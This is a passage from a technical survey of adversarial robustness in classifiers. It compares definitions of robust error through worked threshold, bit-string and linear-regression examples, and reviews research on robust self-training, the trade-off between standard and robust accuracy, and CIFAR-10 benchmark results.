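- Under the error-region definition, it succeeds if h(x') ≠ c(x'), so the predictor has to be right about the input it receives.

Liu uses the same three-way split for quantum classifiers, whose inputs are quantum states. Balcan and colleagues' stability loss is the corrupted-instance definition, and their true label loss is the error-region definition. They also define a constrained adversary, which may use only perturbations with c(x') = c(x) and succeeds if h(x') ≠ c(x').

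Under each definition, the error is the probability that a random x has at least one x' in T(x) on which the attack succeeds. With noiseless labels and 0-1 loss, L_rob is the corrupted-instance error. If we also remove the inconsistent perturbations from T(x), as the consistent robust error does, L_rob becomes the constrained-adversary error.

### A threshold in slightly the wrong place

Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the true label is 1 when x is at least 0.5. The predictor learned a threshold of 0.55, and the adversary may move x by up to 0.1. The table compares this predictor with a perfect one, whose threshold is 0.5.

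| Error | Inputs that count as errors at threshold 0.55 | Error at threshold 0.55 | Error of the perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Constrained adversary | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Corrupted instance | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prediction change | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Error region | 0.40 to 0.65 | 0.25 | 0 |

The predictor is wrong only between 0.50 and 0.55. An input at 0.60 counts as an error under every definition of robust error, because the adversary can move it to 0.52, where the true label is still 1 but the predictor outputs 0.

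An input at 0.42 counts as an error only under the error-region definition. The adversary can move it to 0.52, which changes the true label from 0 to 1, but the predictor still outputs 0. That output matches the original label, so it is not an error under the corrupted-instance definition. The constrained adversary is not allowed to make this move.

An input at 0.47 counts under the corrupted-instance definition because the adversary can move it to 0.56, where the predictor outputs 1, even though that output is correct for 0.56. The error-region definition also counts 0.47, but because the adversary can move it to 0.52.

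The perfect predictor has an error of 0.20 under the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions, because the adversary can push any input that lies within 0.1 of the threshold to the other side. It has no error under the other two definitions, and would also have none under the adaptive robust loss. Diochnos and colleagues note that Tsipras and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition when they prove a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

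The constrained-adversary error is never larger than the corrupted-instance error or the error-region error, because any attack that succeeds under the constrained-adversary definition also succeeds under the other two. Either of those other two errors can be larger than the other, as the two predictors in the table show.

Balcan and colleagues add a variant for cases such as loan applications, where label 1 means approval and an applicant who deserves it has no reason to alter the application. Their incentive-aware adversary perturbs only inputs whose true label is 0. Against this adversary, the threshold of 0.55 has an error of 0.10. Perturbed inputs between 0.45 and 0.50 contribute 0.05, and unperturbed inputs between 0.50 and 0.55 contribute the rest.

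### When the true label changes but the prediction doesn't

Diochnos and colleagues found a much larger gap between the definitions in a problem where each input is a string of 100 random bits. The true label is 1 if every bit in a certain subset is 1, and the adversary may flip bits. One of their learning algorithms, FIND-S, starts by assuming that all 100 bits matter and drops a bit whenever that bit is 0 in a positive example. If 20 or more bits matter, positive examples are so rare that the 7,232 training examples almost never include one. Without one, the algorithm drops nothing, and its predictor outputs 1 only for the string of 100 ones.

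If exactly 20 bits matter, this predictor is wrong on about one input in a million. To make it output 1, the adversary must turn every 0 into a 1, which takes about 50 flips on average. Turning only the relevant zeros into ones takes about 10 flips, and then the true label is 1 but the predictor still outputs 0. So the predictor seems about five times as robust under the prediction-change or corrupted-instance definition as under the error-region definition.

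The gap is even starker if we fix the budget at 21 flips and compute the errors:

| Error with up to 21 flips | Value |
|---|---|
| Error region | 1 |
| Corrupted instance | About 1 in a million |
| Constrained adversary | About 1 in a million |
| Prediction change | About 2 in a billion |

The constrained adversary can't do better than this, no matter how many bits it is allowed to flip. The predictor outputs 1 only when the true label is 1, so the adversary can't cause a false positive without changing the true label.

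Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because it guarantees that the predictor misclassifies the perturbed input. In this example, though, the error under that definition is high mostly because the predictor failed to learn what positive inputs look like, and the adversary only has to produce one. With another learning algorithm, whose rules never contained more bits than the true rule, the definitions gave much closer results.

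The error-region definition is also convenient for proving that robustness is impossible, since the adversary aims for the same set of inputs wherever it starts. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, study input spaces in which most points are close to any set that isn't very small. If a predictor errs on 1% of such a space, most inputs are close to one of its errors. For strings of n random bits, Diochnos and colleagues calculate that about 1.17√n flips can raise the error of any predictor from 1% to 50%, which is 117 flips for 10,000 bits. But the flips may change the true label, so these results don't show that consistent perturbations can raise the error as much.

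### When the definitions coincide

Suppose that labels are deterministic and every perturbation in T(x) is consistent. P(y|x) then puts all its probability on c(x), and P(y|x') puts all of its probability on c(x'). Since the two distributions are equal, c(x') = c(x) for every x' in T(x). It follows that

h(x') ≠ c(x) if and only if h(x') ≠ c(x')

so the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions count the same attacks. The constrained adversary may use every x' in T(x), because none of them changes the true label, and it succeeds on the same ones. The three errors are therefore equal. Balcan and colleagues remark on this equivalence for perturbations that never change the true label, and Diochnos and colleagues call the condition "truth proximity".

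If the true label changes somewhere in T(x) for a share η of inputs, the three errors differ by at most η, because the definitions agree on all other inputs. In the threshold example, η is 0.20. The perfect predictor reaches this limit, with a corrupted-instance error of 0.20 and an error-region error of 0.

The proof requires deterministic labels. In the four-input example, labels were noisy, and the flawed predictor had a robust error of 0.60. An error-region version might instead draw a new label at x' after the adversary chooses x'. This gives 0.55, the same as for an adversary who doesn't see the label. If we take c to be the most likely label at each input, the errors are equal again, at 0.50.

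Prediction change can differ from the other definitions even with deterministic labels and consistent perturbations, because it doesn't involve c. A predictor that always outputs 1 has zero prediction-change error, however often it is wrong. Balcan and colleagues similarly note that a constant function always has certified robustness, a guarantee that the prediction stays the same within some radius.

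If x belongs to T(x), prediction-change error still gives bounds on corrupted-instance error:

prediction change ≤ corrupted instance ≤ standard error + prediction change

The left inequality holds because if the predictions on x and x' differ, at least one of them isn't c(x), and the adversary can present the input that produced it. The right inequality holds because boundary error is never larger than prediction-change error. When the predictor is right on every original input, the standard error is zero and the two definitions agree.

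Liu gives an exact formula for a perturbation that is fixed in advance, such as noise. Let A be the accuracy on the original inputs and A* the probability that the prediction stays the same. The accuracy on perturbed inputs, measured against the original labels, is then

A · A* + (1 − A) · (1 − A*)

For A = 0.95 and A* = 0.90, this gives 0.86. The second term accounts for wrong predictions that the perturbation happens to correct. The formula works for two labels if the perturbation is as likely to change right predictions as wrong ones. Liu states it for any number of labels, provided that all labels are equally common in the data and in the predictions, but this condition isn't enough. Even with balanced labels, a perturbation that changed only the wrong predictions would raise the accuracy to 100%. An adversary changes only the right ones.

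### Robustness relative to a reference classifier

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad et al., 2019) replaces the true label with the output of a reference classifier g, which for images might be human vision. Under its definition, a perturbation of x to x' is adversarial for a predictor f if f and g agree on x, g gives x' the same label as x, and f gives x' a different one. The adversarial risk is the probability that such an x' exists within distance ε of x. If g is the true rule, this risk equals the constrained-adversary error minus the standard error, which is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 for the threshold of 0.55.

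Diochnos and colleagues describe this definition as requiring h(x') to differ from both c(x) and c(x'). This rules out perturbations that change the true label when there are only two labels, but not when there are more. For example, if an attack turns a 6 into a 9 and the predictor outputs "0", the prediction differs from both true labels and so meets the requirement, even though the true label changed.

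Suggala and colleagues consider predictors that minimize

standard error + λ · adversarial risk

where λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of robustness. They prove that if g is a Bayes predictor, then under 0-1 loss every minimizer is also a Bayes predictor, for any λ. The reason is that g has the lowest possible standard error and an adversarial risk of zero, so a predictor with a higher standard error can't match it. They prove a similar result for logistic loss, which is common in training, provided that P(y = 1|x) stays at least some fixed distance from 1/2.

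If the adversary may also use perturbations that change g's label, the result requires a margin, meaning that almost no input lies within ε of a point where the Bayes predictor outputs a different label. Suggala and colleagues prove that without a margin, some other predictor is preferable to every Bayes predictor when λ is large enough.

The result of Dobriban and colleagues for two balanced, normally distributed classes is consistent with this because robust error corresponds to λ = 1. Their example has no margin, yet the Bayes predictor also minimizes robust error. With the numbers used earlier, the Bayes predictor has a standard error of 0.159 and a boundary error of 0.150, while a constant predictor has a standard error of 0.5 and no boundary error. The constant predictor has the lower weighted sum once λ exceeds about 2.3. So a heavy weight on robustness can create a conflict that doesn't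 exist when we minimize robust error itself.

Ruling out perturbations that change the label doesn't make ordinary training safe. In another example from Suggala and colleagues, a few features carry all the information about the label, and a nearly optimal linear classifier gives tiny weights to a huge number of irrelevant features. Suppose there are 90,000 irrelevant features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1/300. If the relevant features separate the class means by six standard deviations, the classifier errs on about 0.2% of inputs, compared with 0.1% for the Bayes predictor. An adversary who shifts each irrelevant feature by 0.06 can change more than 99% of the classifier's predictions. These shifts don't affect P(y|x), so they are consistent and the errors they cause are real.

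The theorem depends on g being a Bayes predictor. Suggala and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when people both provide the labels and serve as the reference. If the labels come from biopsies and the reference is a radiologist, g may have a higher error than the Bayes predictor. The standard error then favors the Bayes predictor and the adversarial risk favors g, so λ again controls a trade-off between the two.

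### Comparing the output with the label distribution at x'

Pang and colleagues extend the error-region idea to predictors that output probabilities. Their self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, is the average over x of the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(y|x') and the predictor's output on x', over all x' in T(x). The usual version uses P(y|x) instead of P(y|x'). They argue that any sensible definition should treat the true distribution as optimal. SCORE does so because the divergence is zero when the predictor outputs P(y|x') at every x'.

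We can see the difference with the two equally likely inputs u and v, where label 1 has probability 0.9 and 0.6 respectively. To keep the numbers simple, we measure distance by the gap between the probabilities of label 1 instead of by the divergence.

| Predictor | Usual robust error | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities, 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Constant forecast of 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

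The constant forecast has a lower error than the true probabilities under the usual definition, which compares each output with the probabilities at both inputs. SCORE reverses this ranking because it compares each output only with the probabilities at its own input.

The main cost of SCORE is that nobody can compute it for real data, since it requires P(y|x') at every perturbed input. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate the gradients that would let them minimize it directly, but the estimates were too noisy. They therefore bound it by the usual robust error, using a true distance such as the one in the table:

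|usual error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual error + C

The constant C measures how much the label distribution varies within the perturbation sets. The upper bound holds because the distance from the output to P(y|x') is at most the output's distance to P(y|x) plus the distance between the two distributions. For u and v, C is 0.30, so the constant forecast's SCORE must be between 0.15 and 0.45. Its actual SCORE is 0.15, the lower bound. The lower bound also shows that SCORE is above zero whenever the usual error is below C.

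These bounds led Pang and colleagues to replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with squared error in existing training methods. On CIFAR-10, this change and a cap on large losses together raised the standard accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 81.5% to 83.8%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 49.6%. The improvement is useful, but it is weak evidence for the new definition because they could measure only the usual accuracies, and squared error might help for other reasons. They also used a different learning rate.

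For 0-1 loss, SCORE compares the predicted label at x' with the most likely label at x'. If the most likely label is the same throughout T(x), this is the usual test, so the paper that defines SCORE leaves the test unchanged. SCORE therefore mainly changes what training should aim for.

SCORE also doesn't measure whether the prediction is correct for the original object. Under SCORE, a confident "healthy" is a good answer for the tampered medical scan, while L_rob counts the missed tumor as an error.

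### What each definition requires

Prediction change requires only the predictor, so we can check it on unlabeled inputs in deployment. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, observe that measures of robustness at a single input usually use prediction change, while accuracy under attack uses the corrupted-instance definition. The corrupted-instance definition requires the labels of the original inputs, which any labeled test set provides.

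The error-region definition requires the true label at x'. Wang and colleagues say that it typically can't be measured for this reason, and Liu leaves it out of the analysis. For the constrained adversary, we need to know only whether the label is the same at x and x'. For some perturbations, such as mirroring a photograph of a dog, we know this from the task itself and don't have to label each perturbed image.

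The choice of definition also depends on what the label describes, as the medical scan shows. The corrupted-instance definition suits labels that describe the object the input represents. If the label describes the input itself, the error-region definition is more suitable. The constrained adversary finds only errors that count under both definitions.

The definition also affects how many predictions a learning algorithm can guarantee. Balcan and colleagues assume that the true rule belongs to a known class and keep every rule in the class that fits the training data. Suppose the rules are thresholds. If the highest training example with label 0 is at 0.48 and the lowest with label 1 is at 0.53, the remaining rules all agree outside the gap between them. Under the error-region or constrained-adversary definition, the algorithm can guarantee its prediction on any input it receives outside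 the gap, however far the adversary has moved it. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the original input could be anywhere within the adversary's reach. If that reach is just under 0.1, the algorithm can guarantee predictions only on inputs up to 0.38 or from 0.63 upward, which is 75% of the interval instead of 95%.

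## Why robust training can still raise standard error when data are limited

With consistent perturbations, the same predictor minimizes both standard and robust error, but a training algorithm has only a finite sample to find it from. Raghunathan and colleagues show that adding consistently perturbed examples to that sample can raise standard error, even though each one is correctly labeled and so adds true information about the target.

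### The staircase

Raghunathan and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in their 2019 paper, using the staircase in which the target is the nearest whole number to the input. To generate an input, they pick a whole number from 0 to s − 1, with each of the first five about twenty times as likely as each later one. They shift it up or down by ε with a small probability δ, then add normally distributed noise to the target. The perturbation set of an input contains the nearest whole number and its two shifted versions, so the sets don't overlap and every perturbation is consistent.

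Both training methods fit a cubic spline, which is a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. Standard training minimizes

sum over i of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ · curvature(f)

where the curvature is the integral of the squared second derivative and λ sets its weight. Robust training replaces each squared error with the largest squared error over the perturbation set of xᵢ. Both problems are convex, so the optimizer can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The splines can also reproduce the staircase exactly. If robust training does worse here, neither the optimizer nor a limited class of functions is to blame.

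With few examples, almost all the training inputs are whole numbers, and a straight line fits them. The line is slightly wrong on shifted inputs, but these are rare. Robust training has to fit a flat step at every training input, which produces a more complicated curve that does badly on stairs missing from the sample. With 40 examples, the robust fit had the higher standard error. With 25,000 examples, the sample included every stair, and the robust fit was close to the true function. It then had the lower standard error because it was also right on shifted inputs missing from the sample.

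A noiseless version in the 2020 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues shows how adding a single correct example can raise standard error. There are ten stairs, the training inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and training picks the curve with the least curvature that passes through all the data. That curve is the line f(x) = x, which correctly predicts 9 at the last stair. Adding the perturbed input 4.5 with its correct target, 4, forces the curve to bend down at the end. Beyond that point, the curve with the least curvature continues in a straight line with a slope of −0.18, so the prediction at 9 falls from 9 to about 3.2. For this reason, perturbations near the edge of the training data raise the error most. The paper also constructs a family of staircases in which the augmented fit's standard error exceeds the ordinary fit's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to s².

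Robust training helps if the true function is flat. In the 2019 paper, a parameter m sets the height of each stair, so m = 0 turns the staircase into a horizontal line and makes the robust predictor as simple as possible. In this case, robust training had a lower standard error than standard training at every sample size, because requiring the same output on x and its shifted versions makes it harder to fit the noise in the targets. Robust training made no difference when the targets had no noise.

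The paper reports the same benefit on MNIST, where adversarial training lowered standard error, especially when examples were scarce. Tsipras and colleagues had found a trade-off for neural networks on this dataset. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the trade-off to adversarial training that had not converged, and it disappeared when they initialized the network's weights differently.

### The smallest parameter that fits the data

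The 2020 paper gives an exact account for linear regression without noise. The target is y = x·θ*, the loss is squared error, and there are fewer training examples than parameters, so many parameter vectors fit the data perfectly. Training picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length, which is also the solution gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero.

The standard fit is the shortest parameter that fits the original examples, and the augmented fit is the shortest one that also fits the perturbed examples. If θ is the fitted parameter, its standard error is

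L_std(θ) = (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*)

where Σ = E[xxᵀ] records how much the inputs vary in each direction. A mistake in the parameter therefore costs more in directions where inputs vary more. But training minimizes the ordinary length of θ, which ignores Σ.

The original examples determine part of θ*, and the shortest fit is zero in all remaining directions. We can split what the standard fit misses into two perpendicular pieces: v, which the perturbed examples reveal, and w, which they don't. The standard fit misses v + w and the augmented fit misses only w. Subtracting their errors gives the paper's Theorem 1:

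L_std(standard fit) − L_std(augmented fit) = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

The term vᵀΣv is the benefit of learning v and is never negative. The term 2wᵀΣv can be negative, because v and w may partly cancel in a direction where inputs vary a lot. Learning v removes the cancellation, so all of w in that direction contributes to the error. If the error this adds is greater than vᵀΣv, the augmented fit has the higher standard error.

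Corollary 1 lists three conditions under which this can't happen:

- Σ is the identity matrix, so inputs vary equally in all directions. The cross term is then zero because v and w are perpendicular.
- The original and perturbed examples together determine every parameter, so w = 0.
- There is one extra example, and it points along an eigenvector of Σ, a direction that Σ stretches without turning. Then Σv is parallel to v and the cross term is again zero.

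(The third condition has to hold for the part of the extra input that is perpendicular to the original training inputs, as the paper's appendix states. The corollary in the main text omits this, and without it the condition isn't sufficient.)

The paper also proves that standard error can increase by a large amount only if θ* is sufficiently longer than the standard fit. In this sense, the true model must be more complex than the standard fit, as the staircase is more complex than the line.

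### An example with three parameters

Let the true parameter be (1, 0, 1), and suppose we have one training input, (0, 0, 1), whose target is 1. The adversary may shift any input by (1, 1, −1). This leaves the target unchanged, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the perturbation is consistent. The first two input coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances 1 and 5. The third can have any distribution, because every fit below gets the third component of the parameter right.

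The shortest parameter that fits the training example is (0, 0, 1). It differs from the true parameter by 1 in the first coordinate, so its standard error is 1. The shift changes its prediction by −1, although the target stays the same. The robust error is therefore the average of the larger of x₁² and (x₁ + 1)², which is 2.40.

Shifting the training input gives (1, 1, 0), also with target 1. To fit it, the first two parameters must add up to 1, and the smallest-norm solution sets each to 1/2. The augmented fit (1/2, 1/2, 1) is closer to the true parameter in Euclidean distance than the standard fit. But it has an error of 1/2 in the second parameter, where the standard fit was right, and inputs vary most in that coordinate. The augmented fit therefore has a standard error of 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 1.5. Its robust error is also 1.5 because the shift no longer changes the prediction.

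In Theorem 1's notation, v = (1/2, 1/2, 0) and w = (1/2, −1/2, 0). The benefit of learning v is 1.5 and the cross term is −2, so the standard error rises by 0.5. If the second variance were below 3, the augmented fit would have the lower standard error.

A second training example can reverse the result. Suppose we add the input (0, 1, 0), whose target is 0. The standard fit's second parameter was already 0, so the fit doesn't change and its standard error is still 1. The augmented fit must now have a first parameter of 1 and a second parameter of 0. It therefore matches the true parameters, and its standard and robust errors are both 0.

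### Robust self-training

Robust self-training uses unlabeled inputs to avoid the extra standard error. It first trains a model in the ordinary way and labels the unlabeled inputs with that model. It then trains a second model adversarially on both the original examples and the newly labeled ones. Several groups, including one with Raghunathan, Duchi and Liang, proposed the method in 2019 to lower robust error. Raghunathan and colleagues also studied its effect on standard error in their 2020 paper.

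For linear regression, they analyze a strict version that considers only parameters that fit the labeled data exactly and make the same prediction on each input as on its perturbed versions. Among these, it chooses the parameters whose predictions on unlabeled inputs have the smallest mean squared difference from those of the standard fit. Distance between parameters now depends on Σ, as standard error does.

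In the example, the candidates have the form (t, 1 − t, 1). The mean squared difference from the standard fit's predictions is t² + 5(1 − t)², which is smallest at t = 5/6.

| Training method | Fitted parameter | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2.40 |
| Augmented | (1/2, 1/2, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Robust self-training | (5/6, 1/6, 1) | 1/6 | 1/6 |

By Theorem 2, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the standard fit, and its robust error equals its standard error. The proof is short and geometric. Of the points that satisfy all of the constraints, which include the true parameter, robust self-training picks the one closest to the standard fit. By Pythagoras' theorem, the standard fit's error therefore equals its squared distance to that point plus that point's error. In the example, the standard fit's error is 1, the squared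 distance is 5/6, and the chosen point's error is 1/6.

The theorem assumes that the target is a noiseless linear function of the input, that the perturbations are consistent, and that unlabeled inputs are unlimited, so Σ is known exactly. The proof needs consistency because if a perturbation changed the target, the true parameter would violate the constraints, and the method could only select wrong parameters.

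The theorem's guarantee for robust self-training is also only relative to the standard fit. Suppose the true parameter in the example is (1/2, 1/2, 1) instead. The training example still has a target of 1 and the shift is still consistent, so all three fits are the same as before. The augmented fit is now exactly right. Robust self-training has a standard error of 2/3, which is below the standard fit's 1.5 but worse than plain augmentation. The training data are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to decide which method to prefer.

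In the staircase simulations, robust self-training with 1,000 unlabeled inputs roughly matched the standard error of ordinary training and had a lower robust error than either ordinary or robust training.

### Overfitting to consistent perturbations

Fitting consistent perturbations too closely can also hurt classification models. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* studies linear classifiers with many more input coordinates than training examples. The label is the sign of the first coordinate, and the other coordinates are irrelevant. Training minimizes the logistic loss on worst-case ℓ∞ perturbations, plus a penalty on the squared length of the parameter vector.

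As the penalty goes to zero, the classifier fits all the perturbed training examples. It then has a higher robust error than a classifier trained with a substantial penalty, an effect called robust overfitting. This happens even without inconsistent perturbations, which change an input's true label and so act like label noise. With a radius of 0.1, about 8% of the training inputs are close enough to the boundary for this to happen. When the researchers allowed only perturbations that left the first coordinate unchanged, and so preserved the true label, the overfitting persisted and robust errors were about the same. They also derived formulas for both errors in the limit of many coordinates and examples, and these predict the same pattern.

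The conjectured cause is how the classifier spreads its weights. An ℓ∞ attack on the irrelevant coordinates can move the classifier's score by ε times the sum of their absolute weights. To keep every perturbed training example at a safe distance from the boundary, training gives small weights to many irrelevant coordinates, which makes the classifier vulnerable to attack on new inputs. With a penalty, the classifier can leave a few examples closer to the boundary and put weight on fewer irrelevant coordinates. In simulations, robust error closely followed how widely the weights were spread.

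Here, test error rises even when every label is correct. This complicates the argument of Dong and colleagues, who took a rise in test error during adversarial training as a sign of noisy labels.

The paper's regression results come from training without perturbations, because training on all consistent perturbations would make the problem too easy. If a linear function is constant in every direction perpendicular to θ*, its parameter is a multiple of θ*, and a single labeled example determines the multiple. This is the case in Corollary 1 where the data determine every parameter. Consistent perturbations can therefore raise or remove standard error in the same kind of model, depending on how many directions they cover.

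### The experiments on CIFAR-10

The table gives the 2020 results of Raghunathan and colleagues, who tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabeled photographs. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classified correctly under the researchers' attacks. For rotations and shifts, adversarial training used the worst of ten random versions of each image.

| Perturbation | Training method | Unlabeled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
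|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Rotations and shifts | Standard | No | 94.6% | 0.2% |
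| Rotations and shifts | Adversarial | No | 95.0% | 73.9% |
| Rotations and shifts | Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 95.8% | 75.1% |

Robust self-training improved on adversarial training in both standard and robust accuracy for both types of perturbation. For ℓ∞ perturbations, though, its standard accuracy was still below that of standard training, whereas in the linear model of Theorem 2 it would be at least as accurate. The fairest comparison is with standard self-training, which used the same unlabeled images and was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than the best robust network. For rotations and shifts, adversarial training was already slightly more accurate than standard training, so there was no trade-off to remove.

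The labels assigned to the unlabeled images also matter. Another method, which only required the network to make similar predictions on each unlabeled image and its perturbed versions, had a standard accuracy of 83.2%, below that of plain adversarial training.

With smaller perturbations, robust self-training beat standard training. On a smaller network, standard training reached 94.6% accuracy. At a radius of 2/255, adversarial training lowered this to 92.7%, while robust self-training raised it to 95.2%. At 1/255, adversarial training reached 94.2% and robust self-training reached 95.6%. Standard training used no unlabeled images in this comparison, so part of robust self-training's gain may come from the additional data.

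To test whether limited data cause the trade-off, the researchers trained networks on random subsets of the 50,000 training images, as small as a fortieth of the full set. They used perturbation radii from 1/255 to 4/255. The gap in standard error between adversarial and standard training shrank as the subsets grew, as it did in the staircase simulations. They extrapolated that the gap would disappear with enough data. The pattern doesn't hold for very small samples. With about 100 images, according to the 2019 paper, the adversarially trained network can be slightly more accurate. Most of the plotted results are averages of only two training runs.

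### The gap today

Accuracies have improved considerably since then. The table lists models on RobustBench for ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, as of April 2026. The last row is the top-ranked model.

| Model | Extra training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 94.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
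| Robust self-training with TRADES, 2019 | 500,000 unlabeled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial training, 2023 | 20 million synthetic images | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial training, 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2019 model's robust accuracy is lower than the 63.1% in the earlier table, which shows how much a stronger attack can reduce measured robustness. The accompanying paper *RobustBench* explains that the benchmark starts with AutoAttack and also invites attacks designed for particular models. One model scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a tailored attack reduced its robust accuracy to 73.1%.

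The gap in standard accuracy between the top model and the standardly trained one is only 1.1 percentage points. Some entries close this gap by combining a robust network with another network, and one of these has 95.2% standard accuracy and 68.1% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the top model's standard and robust accuracies are much lower, at 75.2% and 42.7%.

We would expect a smaller gap if limited data caused the trade-off, but more than the data changed. The 2024 network is much larger than the standardly trained one, and training methods have also improved. The 2023 model is a better comparison because it has the same architecture as the standardly trained network. It is 2.4 points less accurate, and this may understate the gap because the standardly trained network had no extra images. In the 2020 experiments, adding 500,000 unlabeled photographs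 raised the accuracy of standard training to 96.4%.

Researchers still treat the trade-off as an open problem. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that a network classifies correctly but that a perturbation of at most a tenth of the usual radius can push across its decision boundary. Weakening the training perturbations on these images barely affected robust accuracy, and weakening them by a suitable amount improved standard accuracy. Weakening them on the other images made the network much less robust. Wang and colleagues conclude that training with full-size perturbations on images near the boundary complicates the boundary without helping the network learn anything useful.

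This fits the idea that robust training needs a more complex predictor than the data can support, but it also fits a different explanation. If the network's boundary is close to the true one, a full-size perturbation is most likely to change the labels of images near the network's boundary. Weaker perturbations on these images would then help by removing wrong labels from the training data.

### What a shrinking gap can show

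The gap can also shrink to zero when perturbations are inconsistent. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) contains an example. In its simplest form, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ. The model is a weight w between −1 and 1, and its loss is −ywx, so a weight of 1 is best. The adversary may move x by up to ε.

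Let û be the average of yx over the n training examples. Standard training sets w to the sign of û. An attack raises the loss on every example by ε|w|, so robust training uses the sign of û only if |û| > ε. Otherwise, it sets w to zero and ignores the input. The table gives the resulting expected loss on unaltered inputs for μ = 1 and σ = 2, the values in the paper's simulations.

| Training examples | Standard training | Robust training, ε = 0.5 | Robust training, ε = 1.5 |
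|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.37 | −0.30 |
| 16 | −0.95 | −0.84 | −0.16 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.99 | −0.01 |

With the weak adversary (ε = 0.5), the gap between standard and robust training first widens and then closes, because û settles near 1, well above ε. With the strong adversary (ε = 1.5), more data eventually make the robust model worse. û can exceed 1.5 by chance in a small sample, but this becomes less likely as the sample grows, and the weight goes to zero.

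Min and colleagues also describe a medium regime, with ε just below μ, in which the loss falls, then rises, then falls again as data accumulate. This pattern doesn't follow from their definitions. Whenever ε is below μ, more examples make û more likely to exceed ε and less likely to fall below −ε, so the expected loss can only fall.

They find that more data can also raise standard error under 0-1 loss. In a simplified model, each column of a grid has a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ, and training separates them with a boundary that stays at height zero unless the data move it. With no data, the boundary classifies every point correctly. But if the adversary can move points by more than 2μ, then once a positive point appears in the training data, robust training moves the boundary in that column below the negative point and misclassifies it. Each new column in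 the sample therefore adds an error.

Raghunathan et al. (2020) describe the strong adversary's perturbations as large enough to change the true target, and present the weak adversary as another example of a trade-off caused by limited data. But the weak adversary's perturbations also change the label distribution. Moving x from 0 to 0.5 raises the probability of label +1 from 0.50 to 0.56. The gap still closes with more data because, with two balanced classes, the same predictor is best with and without the adversary.

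A gap that shrinks as data grow can therefore occur with both consistent and inconsistent perturbations, and it need not shrink to zero. In the example based on Dobriban and colleagues, when one class made up 20% of the data, the most robust classifier had a standard error 0.025 above the minimum, and no amount of data would remove that difference. We can't tell from a curve that stops at 50,000 images whether the gap will end at zero or slightly above it.

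The staircase and the regression analysis prove that limited data can cause a trade-off even when every perturbation is consistent. The CIFAR-10 experiments make it plausible that limited data account for much of the trade-off in image classifiers. But the experiments compare only the errors of trained networks, so they don't directly show whether an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 leaves P(y|x) unchanged.

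## Whether the perturbations used in tests preserve the label

Raghunathan and colleagues treat small ℓ∞ perturbations as consistent because they are meant to be imperceptible. People who can't see the change will give the same label, so they are both accurate and robust. This reasoning holds for most CIFAR-10 images at the experiments' radius of 8/255, but relabeling suggests that it fails for several percent of them.

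### What the argument from human vision assumes

The argument conflates three claims: that people don't notice the perturbation, that they still give the same label, and that the distribution of their labels stays the same. Consistency requires the third.

People often give an image the same label even when they notice a change. They can see that a photograph of a dog is mirrored, and can see the gray haze that Goodfellow and colleagues added to MNIST digits, but they still recognize the dog and the digits.

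A change that nobody notices can also alter the distribution slightly. Suppose we shorten the top bar of a 7 in a hundred steps, each too small to see, until everyone reads the digit as a 1. The share of people who read it as a 7 falls from 100% to zero, an average of one percentage point per step, so at least some of the steps changed the label distribution. Imperceptibility is therefore evidence, at best, that a perturbation approximately preserves the label distribution.

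The argument also assumes that the perturbation set contains only imperceptible changes. But researchers define the set by a radius, which doesn't guarantee that every change within it is imperceptible.

### Distances between images of different classes

One way to check a radius without asking anyone to label anything is to measure how far apart the classes are. For every training image in four datasets, Yang and colleagues found the nearest training image with a different label. They did the same for every test image, again searching the training set. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances they found. (Restricted ImageNet is a selection of classes from a large collection of photographs.)

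| Dataset | Attack radius | Twice the radius | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
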